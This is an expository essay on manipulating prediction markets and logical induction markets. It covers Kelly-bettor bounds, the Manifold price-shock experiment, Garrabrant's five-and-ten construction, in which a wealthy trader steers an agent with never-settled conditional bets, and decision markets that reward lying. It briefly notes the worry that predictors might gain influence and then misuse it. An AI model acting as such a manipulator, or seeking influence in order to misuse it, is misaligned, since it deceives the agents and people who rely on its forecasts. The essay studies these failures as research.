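All traders follow the Kelly rule, under which a bettor stakes whatever fraction of its wealth makes the expected logarithm of its wealth largest. If a trader gives the event a probability $q$ above the market price $p$, it stakes a fraction $(q-p)/(1-p)$ of its wealth on the event. If $q$ is below $p$, it stakes a fraction $(p-q)/p$ against it. Either way, a trader with a share $w_i$ of all the money and a belief $q_i$ ends up with

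$$\frac{w_i\,(q_i - p)}{p\,(1-p)}$$

shares, where a negative number means a sale. Purchases and sales must cancel, so these numbers add up to zero, and solving for the price gives $p = \sum_i w_i q_i$. The market price is the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by wealth.

Suppose a trader in a market of Kelly bettors has 10 percent of the money and bets as if an event had a probability of 0.9, while everyone else believes the probability is 0.3. The price is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36, so the trader has moved it by 6 cents and staked 84 percent of its wealth to do so. In general, a trader with a share $w$ of the money and a belief $q$ moves the price by $w(q - r)$, where $r$ is the average belief of the others, so its price impact can't exceed $w$. LIA has no such limit, as trader 50 showed, because the other traders may place no orders for a sentence, whereas Kelly bettors bet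 on every event unless they agree with the price.

After the round, each trader's wealth is multiplied by $q_i/p$ if the event happened and by $(1-q_i)/(1-p)$ if it didn't. In the example, the trader's share rises from 10 percent to 25 percent if the event happens and drops to 1.6 percent if it doesn't. As Beygelzimer and colleagues point out, this is Bayes' rule, with each trader's wealth acting as the probability that this trader is right. In their simulation, 100 traders with equal wealth and randomly chosen fixed beliefs bet on a repeated event. After it had happened in 10 of 15 rounds, the wealthiest traders had beliefs near 2/3.

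The same mathematics applies to a trader that sets out to mislead, even if it has no beliefs of its own. Any bet that a trader can cover is the Kelly bet for some belief, so the trader can bet as if it held whichever belief produces the bet it wants.

The wealth changes limit how much damage such a trader can do. Log loss is a standard measure of a forecaster's error. If a forecaster gave probability $p$ to the outcome that occurred, the log loss is $\ln(1/p)$. A forecast of 50 percent has a log loss of 0.69 whether or not the event happens, and a forecast of 10 percent has a log loss of 2.30 if the event happens. Let $L$ be the market's total log loss over all rounds so far, and $L'$ the total for a market with only the other traders.

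In each round, the others' combined share of the money changes by a factor of $r/p$ if the event happens and $(1-r)/(1-p)$ if it doesn't. The presence of the extra trader doesn't change how they divide money among themselves, so $r$ is also the price that they would have set alone. Multiplying the factors from all the rounds gives their combined share as $(1-w)\,e^{L-L'}$, where $w$ is the trader's share at the start. No share can exceed 1, and therefore

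$$L - L' \le \ln\frac{1}{1-w}.$$

A trader that starts with 10 percent of the money can add at most 0.11 to the market's log loss over all time. The limit is 0.69 for a trader that starts with 50 percent and 2.30 for one that starts with 90 percent. A single market forecast of 10 percent for something the other traders knew to be certain would add the full 2.30.

A similar argument limits the number of wrong prices. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that the market's total log loss exceeds that of any single trader by at most $\ln(1/h)$, where $h$ is that trader's starting share. Take an accurate trader, one whose belief in each round is the event's true probability $r$ given everything that has happened so far. In a round with price $p$, the market's log loss exceeds this trader's on average by

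$$r\ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p} \;\ge\; 2\,(r-p)^2.$$

The inequality is a case of Pinsker's inequality from information theory. Each round in which the price is off by $d$ or more thus adds at least $2d^2$ to the expected excess. The total can't pass $\ln(1/h)$, so the expected number of such rounds is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/h)}{2d^2}.$$

| Accurate trader's starting share | Errors of 10 cents or more | Errors of 20 cents or more | Errors of 50 cents or more |
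|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 35 | 8.7 | 1.4 |
| 10 percent | 115 | 29 | 4.6 |
| 1 percent | 230 | 58 | 9.2 |
| one millionth | 691 | 173 | 28 |

The accurate trader's share hardly matters in the long run, since cutting it from 10 percent to one millionth only multiplies the possible errors by six. Large errors are also much rarer than small ones. Suppose a trader with 90 percent of the money stakes everything every round on events with a true probability of 30 percent, while an accurate trader has the other 10 percent. The first price is 93 cents, which is 63 cents too high. But the larger trader goes broke the first time an event fails to happen, so it lasts only 1.4 rounds on average, compared with the 2.9 allowed by the formula.

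These limits depend on every bet settling before the next round and on an accurate trader betting in every round. In LIA, a bet can stay open forever, as can happen with conditional prices, and for some sentences no fast trader is accurate. The bound also limits the number of wrong prices but not when they occur.

The protection weakens further when opponents bet cautiously, as many gamblers do by staking only a fixed fraction of the Kelly amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who stakes a fraction $\lambda$ bets exactly like a full Kelly bettor whose belief is a mixture, with weight $\lambda$ on its own view and the rest on the market price. Its wealth is therefore multiplied by $\lambda$ in the price formula. By treating the price as evidence, it gives more influence to whoever moved the price. If the 90 percent majority in the earlier example stake a fifth of the Kelly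 amount, their wealth counts as 18 percent against the misleading trader's 10 percent, and the price rises from 36 cents to 51.

### Do manipulators attract opponents?

Economists have asked similar questions about prediction markets, where people bet on elections and other events. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A manipulator can aid prediction market accuracy*, argue that someone who tries to distort a price can make it more accurate on average. They use a model in the style of Albert Kyle, in which traders with inside information hide among traders who buy and sell for other reasons. They add a manipulator who has a target price and whose dissatisfaction grows with the square of the price's distance from that target. The other traders know that the manipulator exists but aren't sure of the target.

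If other traders expect the manipulator to push the price up by a certain amount, they can sell enough to cancel it, so in the model the manipulator's average target has no effect on the price. They can't predict how far the actual target will differ from the average, and this difference acts like random noise in the market. Anyone who knows what the shares are really worth can profit from noise, so a less predictable manipulator makes research into their value more profitable. More traders then do that research, and the price can become more accurate on average.

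The blog post *Rah Price Manipulators* defends this theory against the objection that coal and oil companies would corrupt a betting market on climate change. It accepts that a manipulator who buys raises the price if everyone else's actions stay fixed. Accuracy improves only on average, over all the targets the manipulator might have had and all the information others might have found. The result is therefore much less reassuring for an agent that reads one price on one day, since the manipulator may have succeeded in moving that price. The post presents the theory as grounds for a reasonable presumption, not as an absolute guarantee.

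Each of LIA's traders is a fixed program, so none of them decides whether to do research. The programs that would profit from a manipulator's mistakes are on the list from the start, and they gain influence by winning its money, much as accurate Kelly bettors do. Some are better informed than the opponents in the model, because if the manipulator is an efficiently computable trader, another such trader can contain a copy of its program and work out exactly what it will order. But that opponent may be far down the list and start with a tiny weight, and knowing the manipulator's orders helps little without a better estimate of whether the sentence is true.

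The argument is weaker if the manipulator's opponents have little money. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), an earlier version of the work, assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit and don't hold back for fear of a loss. LIA's budgets force its traders to hold back, so a manipulator could outspend the traders who know better.

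Laboratory experiments on market manipulation have had mixed results. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Market Observers?*, traders with private information exchanged simple assets while outside observers forecast the assets' values from the prices alone. The traders who were rewarded for influencing the forecasts tried to move prices, but there was no evidence that the forecasts got worse. Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) gave manipulators plenty of money and no aim other than manipulation. These manipulators could destroy the market's ability to gather information, and they misled people who relied on its prices.

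### Shocking the prices of 817 real markets

Historical cases of manipulation are hard to judge, because nobody knows what the price would have been without it. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, avoided this problem by running a randomised experiment on Manifold, a website where about 10,000 active users bet on thousands of questions. Users bet with a play currency that they could convert into donations to charity. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought enough "yes" shares to raise the price by 5 percentage points in one group, enough "no" shares to lower it by 5 points in another, and left the third alone. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

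Immediately after the bets, the average price was about 10 points higher in the "yes" group than in the "no" group. If other traders had fully corrected the shocks, the gap would have closed.

| Time after the bets | Remaining gap | Share of the shock undone |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7.5 points | 25 percent |
| 30 days | 6.9 points | 31 percent |
| 60 days | 5.6 points | 44 percent |

The gap was statistically significant each time. Other traders pushed the prices back, as the theory predicts, mostly in the first week, but more than half of the shock remained after two months. The researchers had expected much more correction. In an earlier experiment, Colin Camerer placed large bets on racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later, and the effect disappeared within around 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that because races are so frequent, bettors may broadly agree on what the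 odds should be, which would make the odds harder to shift.

Some markets corrected more than others. In the week after the bets, markets with an above-median number of traders undid 33 percent of the shock, and the others undid 17 percent. Markets with heavier recent trading undid about 51 percent, against 19 percent for the rest. Markets whose question also appeared on Metaculus, another forecasting site, undid 47 percent, against 23 percent for the rest. Only the difference in recent trading was significant at the usual 5 percent level, and the researchers did not assign these characteristics at random, so some other feature of the busy markets could explain the pattern. Still, all three differences are in the direction we would expect if opposing demand reversed the shocks.

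A model in the paper may explain why the correction is incomplete. Its simulated traders maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth, as Kelly bettors do, and they disagree about the event. When an outsider pushes the price up from 50 to 55 percent, the traders sell, but each has limited money and takes on more risk with every share sold. Eleven traders undo only about 40 percent of the push, and larger groups undo more. If the traders instead adopt the market price as their own belief, they undo nothing, which is the extreme case of the cautious bettors above.

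On Manifold, an automated market maker holds a reserve of shares and raises its price as people buy. In the simulated market, it starts with 1,000 "yes" and 1,000 "no" shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Moving the price from 50 to 55 percent therefore costs about 105 units of currency, and moving it from 50 to 90 percent costs 2,000, even if nobody else trades. LIA has no such reserve, so a lone trader there meets no resistance.

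On the other hand, a price on Manifold stays where the last trade left it until someone trades again, so some of the persistence may be due to few people paying attention. In LIA, an old purchase doesn't keep the new price in place. The experiment is evidence that opponents with limited money and differing beliefs correct a price only partly, but it is weaker evidence about how long a distortion would last in LIA.

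The bets were also small. The researchers left out any market where a 5-point move would have cost more than 200 units of the play currency, then worth 2 dollars. In a follow-up on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into US dollars, they moved prices by 4 points at an average cost of about 16 dollars. Prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on each of the six days with full data, though the gap shrank substantially. Rasooly and Rozzi think their single bets understate what a determined manipulator could do with repeated ones, but they expect a very large shock would look implausible to other traders and might not last.

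There is less evidence about very wealthy manipulators. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that many of the studies behind prediction markets' good reputation used platforms such as the Iowa Electronic Markets, which limited each person to small positions. The paper simulates a market without such limits, where a biased trader with a very large budget trades among people who partly follow the price, to examine when the distortion persists. LIA doesn't limit positions either, except through traders' budgets.

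People can also manipulate a bet by changing its outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) studies very short-term bets on the website Polymarket about the price of an asset. A trader who holds such a bet can buy or sell the asset just before the deadline to move the price that decides who wins. Polymarket has since switched to settling these bets on an average price over a period of time, which sharply reduced the practice. A trader in a logical induction market can affect the truth of sentences about the market's own prices, and about an agent that acts on those prices, but not of sentences about the digits of pi.

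## Can a trader steer a decision with bets that are never settled?

In a market of Kelly bettors, a misleading trader loses money each time events prove it wrong. But it loses nothing on forecasts about actions that an agent decides not to take, because nobody finds out whether those forecasts were wrong.

The simplest way for an agent to choose by prices is to look up the market's forecast for each available action and take the action with the highest one. Its action on day $n$ is then

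$$A_n = \arg\max_a\ \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a),$$

where the utility $U_n$ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good the outcome is, and $\mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = a)$ is the utility that the market expects if the agent takes action $a$. Philosophers call this rule evidential decision theory, because the agent treats its own action as evidence about the outcome. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, a forum post, gives a Dutch book argument in its favour: an agent will accept bets that guarantee a loss if it expects one result "if I did this" and a different one "given that I do this".

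The rule has a problem when the agent is a fixed program, because the program can output only one action and supposing that it outputs another contradicts logic. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) left open which laws of logic to give up when supposing this, and how that should affect other beliefs. A logical induction market at least supplies a number, because a false sentence can have a price above zero until the deductive process refutes it.

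### Conditional prices and conditional bets

Garrabrant and colleagues define the price of $\phi$ given $\psi$ as a ratio of two ordinary prices:

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\phi \mid \psi) = \frac{\mathbb{P}_n(\phi \text{ and } \psi)}{\mathbb{P}_n(\psi)}.$$

Garrabrant and colleagues cap the conditional price of $\phi$ given $\psi$ at 1, because early prices can be logically inconsistent. In their example, "$\phi$ and $\psi$" costs 12 cents on day 17 while $\psi$ costs 1 cent, so without the cap, dividing the first price by the second would give a conditional probability of 1,200 percent. They also set the conditional price to 1 whenever the price of $\psi$ is 0.

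*Axioms for Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2011) derives the same ratio from betting behaviour. Suppose someone is willing to bet on the combined results of two horse races, and then learns who won the first. Now only the payouts for that winner matter. Dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum makes them add up to 1 without changing which bets the person accepts.

Traders can make conditional bets with ordinary shares. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* describes the usual method, which is to bet on "$\phi$ and $\psi$" and hedge with a bet on "not $\psi$". Write $q$ for the conditional price, and suppose that the prices of $\psi$ and "not $\psi$" add up to 1 dollar. The trader buys one share of "$\phi$ and $\psi$" and $q$ shares of "not $\psi$", which together cost

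$$q\,\mathbb{P}_n(\psi) + q\,\big(1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\psi)\big) = q.$$

If $\psi$ is false, the hedge pays $q$ dollars and the trader gets its money back. If $\psi$ is true, the trader has paid $q$ dollars for a share worth 1 dollar if $\phi$ is true and nothing otherwise.

An agent needs expected utilities as well as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues build the expectation of a number between 0 and 1 from the prices of sentences about its size:

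$$\mathbb{E}_n(U) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{P}_n\big(U > i/n\big).$$

If the market is certain on day 10 that $U$ is 0.5, the five sentences from "$U > 0$" to "$U > 0.4$" cost 1 dollar each and the other five cost nothing, so the expectation is 0.5. The agent reads the conditional expectation, which is the same sum computed with conditional prices.

### Unlikely actions have fragile forecasts

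The conditional price of a good outcome is the price of "the agent takes this action and it goes well" divided by the price of "the agent takes this action", so a small change in the first price has a large effect when the second is low. Suppose the first price is 0.9 cents and the second is 1 cent, which makes the conditional price 0.009/0.01 = 0.9. If a trader pushes the first price down by 0.4 cents, the conditional price drops to 0.005/0.01 = 0.5. For an action with a price of 50 cents, the same push would only lower the conditional price from 0.9 to 0.892. Moving the first price by $\delta$ moves the conditional price by $\delta$ divided by the price of the action.

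The push can also be cheap. In the earlier example, the other traders buy or sell 10 more shares for each dollar that a price moves. To push the price of an ordinary sentence from 90 cents to 50 against that demand, a trader has to sell 4 shares at 50 cents, and it loses 2 dollars if the sentence is true. To push the combined sentence from 0.9 cents to 0.5, it has to sell only 0.04 shares. It loses about 4 cents if the agent takes the action and the action goes well. If the agent doesn't take the action, the trader loses nothing and keeps the 0.02 cents that the buyers paid.

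A trader that lowers the forecast for an action makes the agent less likely to take that action, so the trader's own bets are less likely to ever settle.

### The five-and-ten problem

The standard example of a decision that goes wrong in this way is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either 5 dollars or 10 and wants as much money as possible. The wiki entry *5-and-10* describes the faulty reasoning informally. The agent supposes that it will choose the 5. It knows that it always picks the larger amount, so if it chooses the 5, then 5 dollars must be more than 10. It concludes that it should choose the 5.

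*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, shows that a formal agent can make a similar mistake. The agent searches for a proof of what it would get from each action. It takes the 5 if it finds a proof that the 5 has a higher payoff, and takes the 10 if the search fails. Let $S$ be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0". If $S$ had a proof, the agent would find it and take the 5. That would make $S$ true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can itself prove that if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true. By Löb's theorem, any system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence. Given enough time, the agent therefore proves $S$ and takes the 5.

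Demski and Garrabrant call such a misleading "what if" a spurious counterfactual. More thinking doesn't help this agent, because believing the counterfactual makes it act in a way that keeps the counterfactual true.

### Garrabrant's construction

Scott Garrabrant, the first author of the 2016 paper, builds a market version of the problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The utility is $U_n = A_n/10$, so the agent gets 0.5 for taking the 5 and 1 for taking the 10. Its program is

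$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10), \\ 10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A trader with enough wealth could keep the agent from learning to take the 10. Suppose the market is built like LIA, except that one trader starts with most of the wealth. Every day, this trader spends its wealth on conditional bets that hold the forecast for the 5 at about 0.5 and the forecast for the 10 at about 0. The other traders are too poor to move either forecast much. (In LIA, the wealthy trader would have to keep a little back, because Budgeter shuts off a trader that stakes everything.)

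The agent compares 0.5 with 0 and takes the 5. The trader's bets about the 5 were accurate, and they settle. Its bets about the 10 were far off, but they are void because the agent didn't take the 10. The trader therefore has as much money as before and can do the same the next day, so the agent takes the 5 forever.

This schedule assumes that the deductive process publishes the values of $A_n$ and $U_n$ in time for day $n+1$, which frees the trader's money. If publication takes longer, the trader can use the same method on days that are far enough apart.

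The trader also loses a little money because of how conditional prices are defined. If the price of "$A_n = 10$" were 0, every conditional price given the 10 would be 1 by convention. The forecast for the 10 would then be 1, and the agent would take the 10. To prevent this, the trader must keep buying "$A_n = 10$" at some price above zero, and it loses what it pays. But the price can be tiny. Suppose it is 1 cent on the first day and halves every day, and the other traders have 0.2 cents between them. They can sell only about 0.002 shares a day, so the trader loses less than a hundredth of a cent over all time.

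The construction proves that some logical inductor makes this agent choose badly every day from some point on, even though no efficiently computable trader exploits the market. It doesn't prove this for every logical inductor. A rich trader that held the forecasts at 0.5 and 1 would make the same agent take the 10 every day, and its bets would be accurate too. Both markets satisfy the logical induction criterion, so the criterion doesn't determine which action the agent takes.

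### Why other traders don't correct the forecast

Other traders can bet that the 10 would pay in full, conditional on the agent taking it. These bets are also void when the agent takes the 5, so the traders who are right about the 10 gain nothing from the trader who is wrong. Among Kelly bettors, settled bets move money towards the more accurate traders, but if the bets about the 10 are never settled, the wrong trader can keep its starting advantage forever.

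A trader with wealth $w$ can hold the forecast for the 10 at $h/(w+h)$ against opponents who stake their whole wealth $h$ on conditional bets in favour of the 10, by the same calculation as for ordinary prices. This is below 0.5 whenever the trader has more money than they do. In LIA, the traders' total wealth stays below 3 dollars, so if one trader has 2 dollars and never loses any, the others always have less than 1 dollar between them and can never outspend it. That trader can therefore keep the forecast for the 10 below 1/3.

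Opponents get more leverage if they leave out the hedge and just buy shares of "the agent takes the 10 and gets full utility". These shares can be so cheap that a poor trader can afford many of them. If it buys enough to raise their price sharply, the agent might take the 10 after all, and the shares would pay out far more than they cost.

The rich trader can prevent this by also raising the price of "the agent takes the 10". Suppose the rich trader has 2 dollars, the other traders have 0.2 cents between them, and one of them spends 0.1 cents on the cheap shares. The rich trader sells it one share at 0.1 cents, and would lose just under a dollar if the agent took the 10. The rich trader also buys shares of "the agent takes the 10 and gets nothing" at 0.9 cents. The price of taking the 10 is now 1 cent, so the forecast for it is 0.1/1 = 0.1. The remaining opponents have 0.1 cents, enough to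 sell about a thousandth of a share, so holding up this price costs the rich trader about a thousandth of a cent. The agent takes the 5, so the rich trader keeps the 0.1 cents that its opponent spent, and anyone who keeps betting this way runs out of money.

### Would respect for proofs be enough?

In a comment on *Two Major Obstacles*, Sam Eisenstat pointed out that ideas from proof-based agents can solve this instance. He would require prices to obey propositional logic at all times and to be 1 dollar for every sentence already proved. LIA doesn't guarantee this, because its MarketMaker sets prices without using proofs.

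His change works because "if $A_n = 10$ then $U_n = 1$" follows in a few lines from the definition of $U_n$, so the deductive process soon starts publishing each such sentence by the day it concerns. Once it does, the price of "the agent takes the 10 and gets less than full utility" must be 0, so the forecast for the 10 is 1, whatever the rich trader orders. (If the price of taking the 10 is 0, the convention also gives 1.) The forecast for the 5 can't be higher than 1, so the agent takes the 10.

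Eisenstat regarded the example as an illustration, though. He was interested in problems where the agent can't prove what an action leads to with the computing power it has, and must generalise from experience instead. Respect for proofs gives much less protection there. For example, suppose the 10 gives full utility if a long computation outputs "yes" and nothing if it outputs "no". The market has seen many similar computations output "yes", so it prices "yes" at 99 cents, and it prices "the agent takes the 10" at 1 cent. Propositional logic requires only that

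$$\mathbb{P}_n(\text{yes} \mid A_n = 10) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{1 - \mathbb{P}_n(\text{yes})}{\mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 10)} = 1 - \frac{0.01}{0.01} = 0.$$

The whole 1 percent chance of "no" can fall on the case where the agent takes the 10. The forecast for the 10 is then 0, even though the market gives a 99 percent chance that the 10 would pay in full. A rich trader can keep the prices at these levels with conditional bets, which are again canceled when the agent takes the 5.

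Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar limit for proof-based agents. An agent that acts on the shortest proof it can find takes the 10 when the payoffs are easy to work out. If the program that determines the payoffs is harder to analyse, a spurious proof can be shorter than one that works out the actual payoffs, and the agent takes the 5 again.

Another commenter, cousin_it, noted that an agent with an oracle (an imaginary device that answers questions no program can settle) avoids the five-and-ten problem without any special rule, and concluded that the problem comes from approximating such an agent. Eisenstat thought it would be interesting to borrow more ideas from the oracle setting, but expected that learning from experience would need new ideas.

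### Would subsidised opponents be enough?

A commenter called William_S asked whether a trader with most of the wealth represents the fundamental difficulty or is just one way the decision rule can fail. In case it does represent the fundamental difficulty, he suggested that whenever the agent faces a decision, the market could add traders with enough money to keep every action's probability above some minimum. He hoped this would make the misleading trader lose its wealth.

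Eisenstat addressed whether the rich trader is representative with the defence of worst-case analysis described earlier, and added that part of his reason was the "malignancy of the universal prior". The universal prior is an idealised forecaster that weights all programs by simplicity. The worry is that some of those programs might predict well in order to gain influence and then misuse it.

He didn't see how the subsidy would work. The misleading trader's conditional bets are void unless the agent takes the action, so raising the market's probability for the action costs the trader nothing. The agent has to take the action sometimes, which is the idea behind exploration.

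The subsidy makes the forecast harder to move. If it raises the price of an action from 1 cent to 20 cents, lowering the conditional price from 0.9 to 0.5 requires shifting the combined price by 8 cents instead of 0.4 cents. But a trader with most of the money can still afford to do this. The subsidised traders also pay 20 cents for each share of "the agent takes the 10", and lose it every day that the agent takes the 5. Their money goes to whoever sells them the shares, which could be the misleading trader.

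Giving an action a higher probability does not make the forecast of its outcome sensible either. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects a damaged agent to do badly, so it keeps going left. The probability of going right is above zero, so the forecast for going right is well defined, but it only describes what would happen if the agent malfunctioned.

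### Why the wealth bound gives no protection

All the limits on a trader's influence depend on the trader losing money, and in Garrabrant's construction it loses almost none. It can control the agent's choice without exceeding the 3-dollar cap. A trader with 2 dollars can hold the forecast for the 10 near zero on one day or on a billion days and still have nearly all of its money afterwards.

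## Does random exploration make a misleading trader pay?

An agent explores when it takes each available action with some small probability $\varepsilon$, regardless of the forecasts. Bets about the 10 then sometimes settle, and when they do, a trader that has kept the forecast for the 10 far too low loses money.

The exploration has to be hard to predict. If the agent took the 10 on every hundredth day, a misleading trader could make the forecast accurate on those days and false on the other 99. But the agent is a fixed program with no source of randomness. In a 2020 talk, *What Would I Do?*, Garrabrant shows how such a program can use the market instead. His simplest program goes left if the price of "the program goes left" is below 50 cents, and goes right otherwise. Like the sentence $\chi$ in the discussion of continuous trading rules, this sentence is true exactly when its own price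 is below 50 cents, so no fast trader can reliably guess which way the program will go. With a threshold of $\varepsilon$ instead of 50 cents, the program goes left with a probability of about $\varepsilon$, as far as any fast trader can tell.

In *Two Major Obstacles*, Garrabrant adds this device to the agent that chooses between 5 and 10 dollars:

$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 5) < \varepsilon, \\ 10 & \text{if } \mathbb{P}_n(A_n = 10) < \varepsilon, \\ 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10), \\ 10 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

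He reports that this agent converges to taking the 10 on all but a share $\varepsilon$ of days, in the sense that the lower density of the days on which it takes the 5 is at most $\varepsilon$. So the share of days so far on which it took the 5 keeps returning to about $\varepsilon$ or less, but it may be higher in between.

### How long the trader's money lasts

The convergence result describes the long run and gives no date by which the agent stops being misled. For a rough estimate, suppose the misleading trader has 3 dollars, just above the most that LIA allows, and must sell one conditional share in the 10 each day at a price near zero. Each time the agent explores the 10, the trader loses about 1 dollar. It goes broke after three explorations, which take $3/\varepsilon$ choices on average. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ that is 300 choices, but the number varies widely. In nine cases out of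 ten, the money lasts between 80 and 630 choices.

Without exploration, the same trader could control the agent forever. Exploration limits how long this control can last, but the limit gets longer as $\varepsilon$ gets smaller. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the agent explore the 5 more often, even after the trader is broke. The table shows roughly how often an agent would wrongly take the 5 in its first million choices.

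| $\varepsilon$ | Wrong choices while the trader has money | Wrong choices from later exploration | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30 | 100,000 | 100,030 |
| 0.01 | 300 | 10,000 | 10,300 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 100 | 30,100 |

Over $N$ choices, the total number of mistakes is about $3/\varepsilon + \varepsilon N$, which is smallest at $\varepsilon = \sqrt{3/N}$. For a million choices, the best exploration rate is about 0.0017, which gives about 3,500 mistakes.

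The calculation fixes the trader's stake at one share, but in a market the trader has to match whatever its opponents bet on the 10 to keep the forecast for the 10 just below 0.5. Suppose the trader has 2 dollars, and its opponents have 0.2 cents and stake nearly all of it every day. Each exploration then roughly doubles the opponents' money at the trader's expense. After nine explorations they have about 1.02 dollars and the trader has 98 cents, so it can no longer hold the forecast down. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ this takes about 900 choices. Opponents who started with only a millionth of all the money would need 19 explorations, or about 1,900 choices. The trader's starting advantage therefore matters much less than the exploration rate.

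A rich trader could instead try to stop the exploration. The agent explores the 10 only when the price of "the agent takes the 10" is below $\varepsilon$, so the trader can buy shares of that sentence to hold its price just above the threshold. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, opponents can then sell shares at 1 cent each, and those shares turn out to be worthless. This earns the opponents about 1 percent a day on the money they risk, so their 0.2 cents would grow to a dollar in about 620 days. *Density Zero Exploration* (2017), a forum post presenting an idea of Garrabrant's, concludes that with a fixed $\varepsilon$ the agent takes every action infinitely often whatever the traders do, so no trader can make a good action look bad every time without losing all its money.

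These durations assume that bets settle before the next choice and that some opponents forecast the 10 correctly. Slower settlement or worse opponents would give the trader more time.

### Why decision markets need random choices

A similar result holds for decision markets. Robin Hanson proposed running one conditional prediction market for each possible action, taking the action with the best forecast, and voiding the other markets. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) shows how an expert can profit from lying in such a market.

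In their example, a manager wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60 percent chance and developer B an 80 percent chance. An expert believes the right chances are 70 and 80 percent, and the market pays experts for improving its forecasts. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because the forecast for B was already right. If the expert raises A's forecast to 70 percent and falsely lowers B's to 69, the manager hires A. The expert then collects the reward for correcting A's forecast, and the false forecast for B is never tested.

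Othman and Sandholm (2010) had already formalised the problem. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts their example of a single expert whose score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. One action has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 25 percent. If the expert is honest, the decision maker takes the better action and the expert scores $\ln 0.5 = -0.69$ on average. If the expert claims that the better action has only a 20 percent chance, the decision maker takes the other one, and the expert scores −0.56 on average because that action's outcome is easier to predict.

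Unlike these experts, LIA's traders don't choose their bets to earn money, but they too lose no money for false forecasts about actions that aren't taken.

Chen and colleagues call a decision market strictly proper if an honest report always earns an expert more on average than any other report. They prove that payments can make a decision market strictly proper if and only if the decision maker gives every action a positive probability.

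To see why the probability must be positive, suppose two experts disagree only about what would follow from action $k$, which the decision maker never takes. The payment never depends on the outcome of $k$, so any given report has the same average payment under both experts' beliefs. A report that is strictly best for one expert is therefore strictly best for the other. Honesty would require them to submit different reports, so it can't be strictly best for both.

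For the other direction, the paper constructs suitable payments. Let $s_o(P_a)$ be an ordinary payment that rewards honesty when an expert forecasts $P_a$ for action $a$ and the outcome is $o$. If the decision maker takes action $a$ with probability $d_a$, the expert receives

$$S_{a,o} = \frac{1}{d_a}\, s_o(P_a).$$

A forecast about an action with a probability of 5 percent pays 20 times the ordinary amount, but only one time in 20. A forecast's average value therefore doesn't depend on how likely the action is.

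In the hiring example, suppose the ordinary payment is a quadratic score, which falls by $2d^2$ on average when a forecast is off by $d$. Correcting A's forecast by 10 points earns 0.02 on average, whoever the manager is likely to hire. Moving B's forecast 11 points away from the truth loses 0.024 on average, so the lie now loses more than correcting A's forecast earns, even if it makes the manager very unlikely to hire B.

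The decision maker has to fund these payments. If an action has a one in a million chance of being taken, the ordinary payment is multiplied by a million. Chen and colleagues show that the decision maker's worst possible loss grows without limit as the probability of any action approaches zero. They also work out the best rule for a limited budget. If the ordinary payments can't exceed 1 dollar and the budget is 100 dollars, each action needs a probability of at least 1 percent. The decision maker can give the remaining probability to the favourite, which gets 99 percent in total if there are two actions.

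In LIA, multiplying the payments on conditional bets would not make a misleading trader pay more. One bet with payments multiplied by 100 is equivalent to 100 ordinary bets, which a trader can already place if it can cover them. A trader with 3 dollars could cover only a hundredth as many enlarged bets as ordinary ones.

It may also be hard to believe that the decision maker will randomise. Chen and colleagues point out that a manager who prefers fast developers has no reason to hire a slow one once the forecasts are in. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at random, and may not know the exact probability they give each action.

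Later work therefore tries to avoid random choices. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, ask a single expert only to recommend an action. The expert can then be paid according to the result, which aligns the expert's interests with the decision maker's for a broad class of preferences. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) has experts forecast proxies for an action's consequences. People can observe these proxies whichever action the decision maker takes.

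Hudson's own method scores two or more forecasters against each other, so that one gains only what the others lose. In one version, the decision maker believes the most favourable forecast for each action. A forecaster who knows that the 10 is good can then get it chosen and profit from a rival who called it bad. The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. It also relies on one honest forecaster's ability to change the choice, which a trader with little money in LIA doesn't have.

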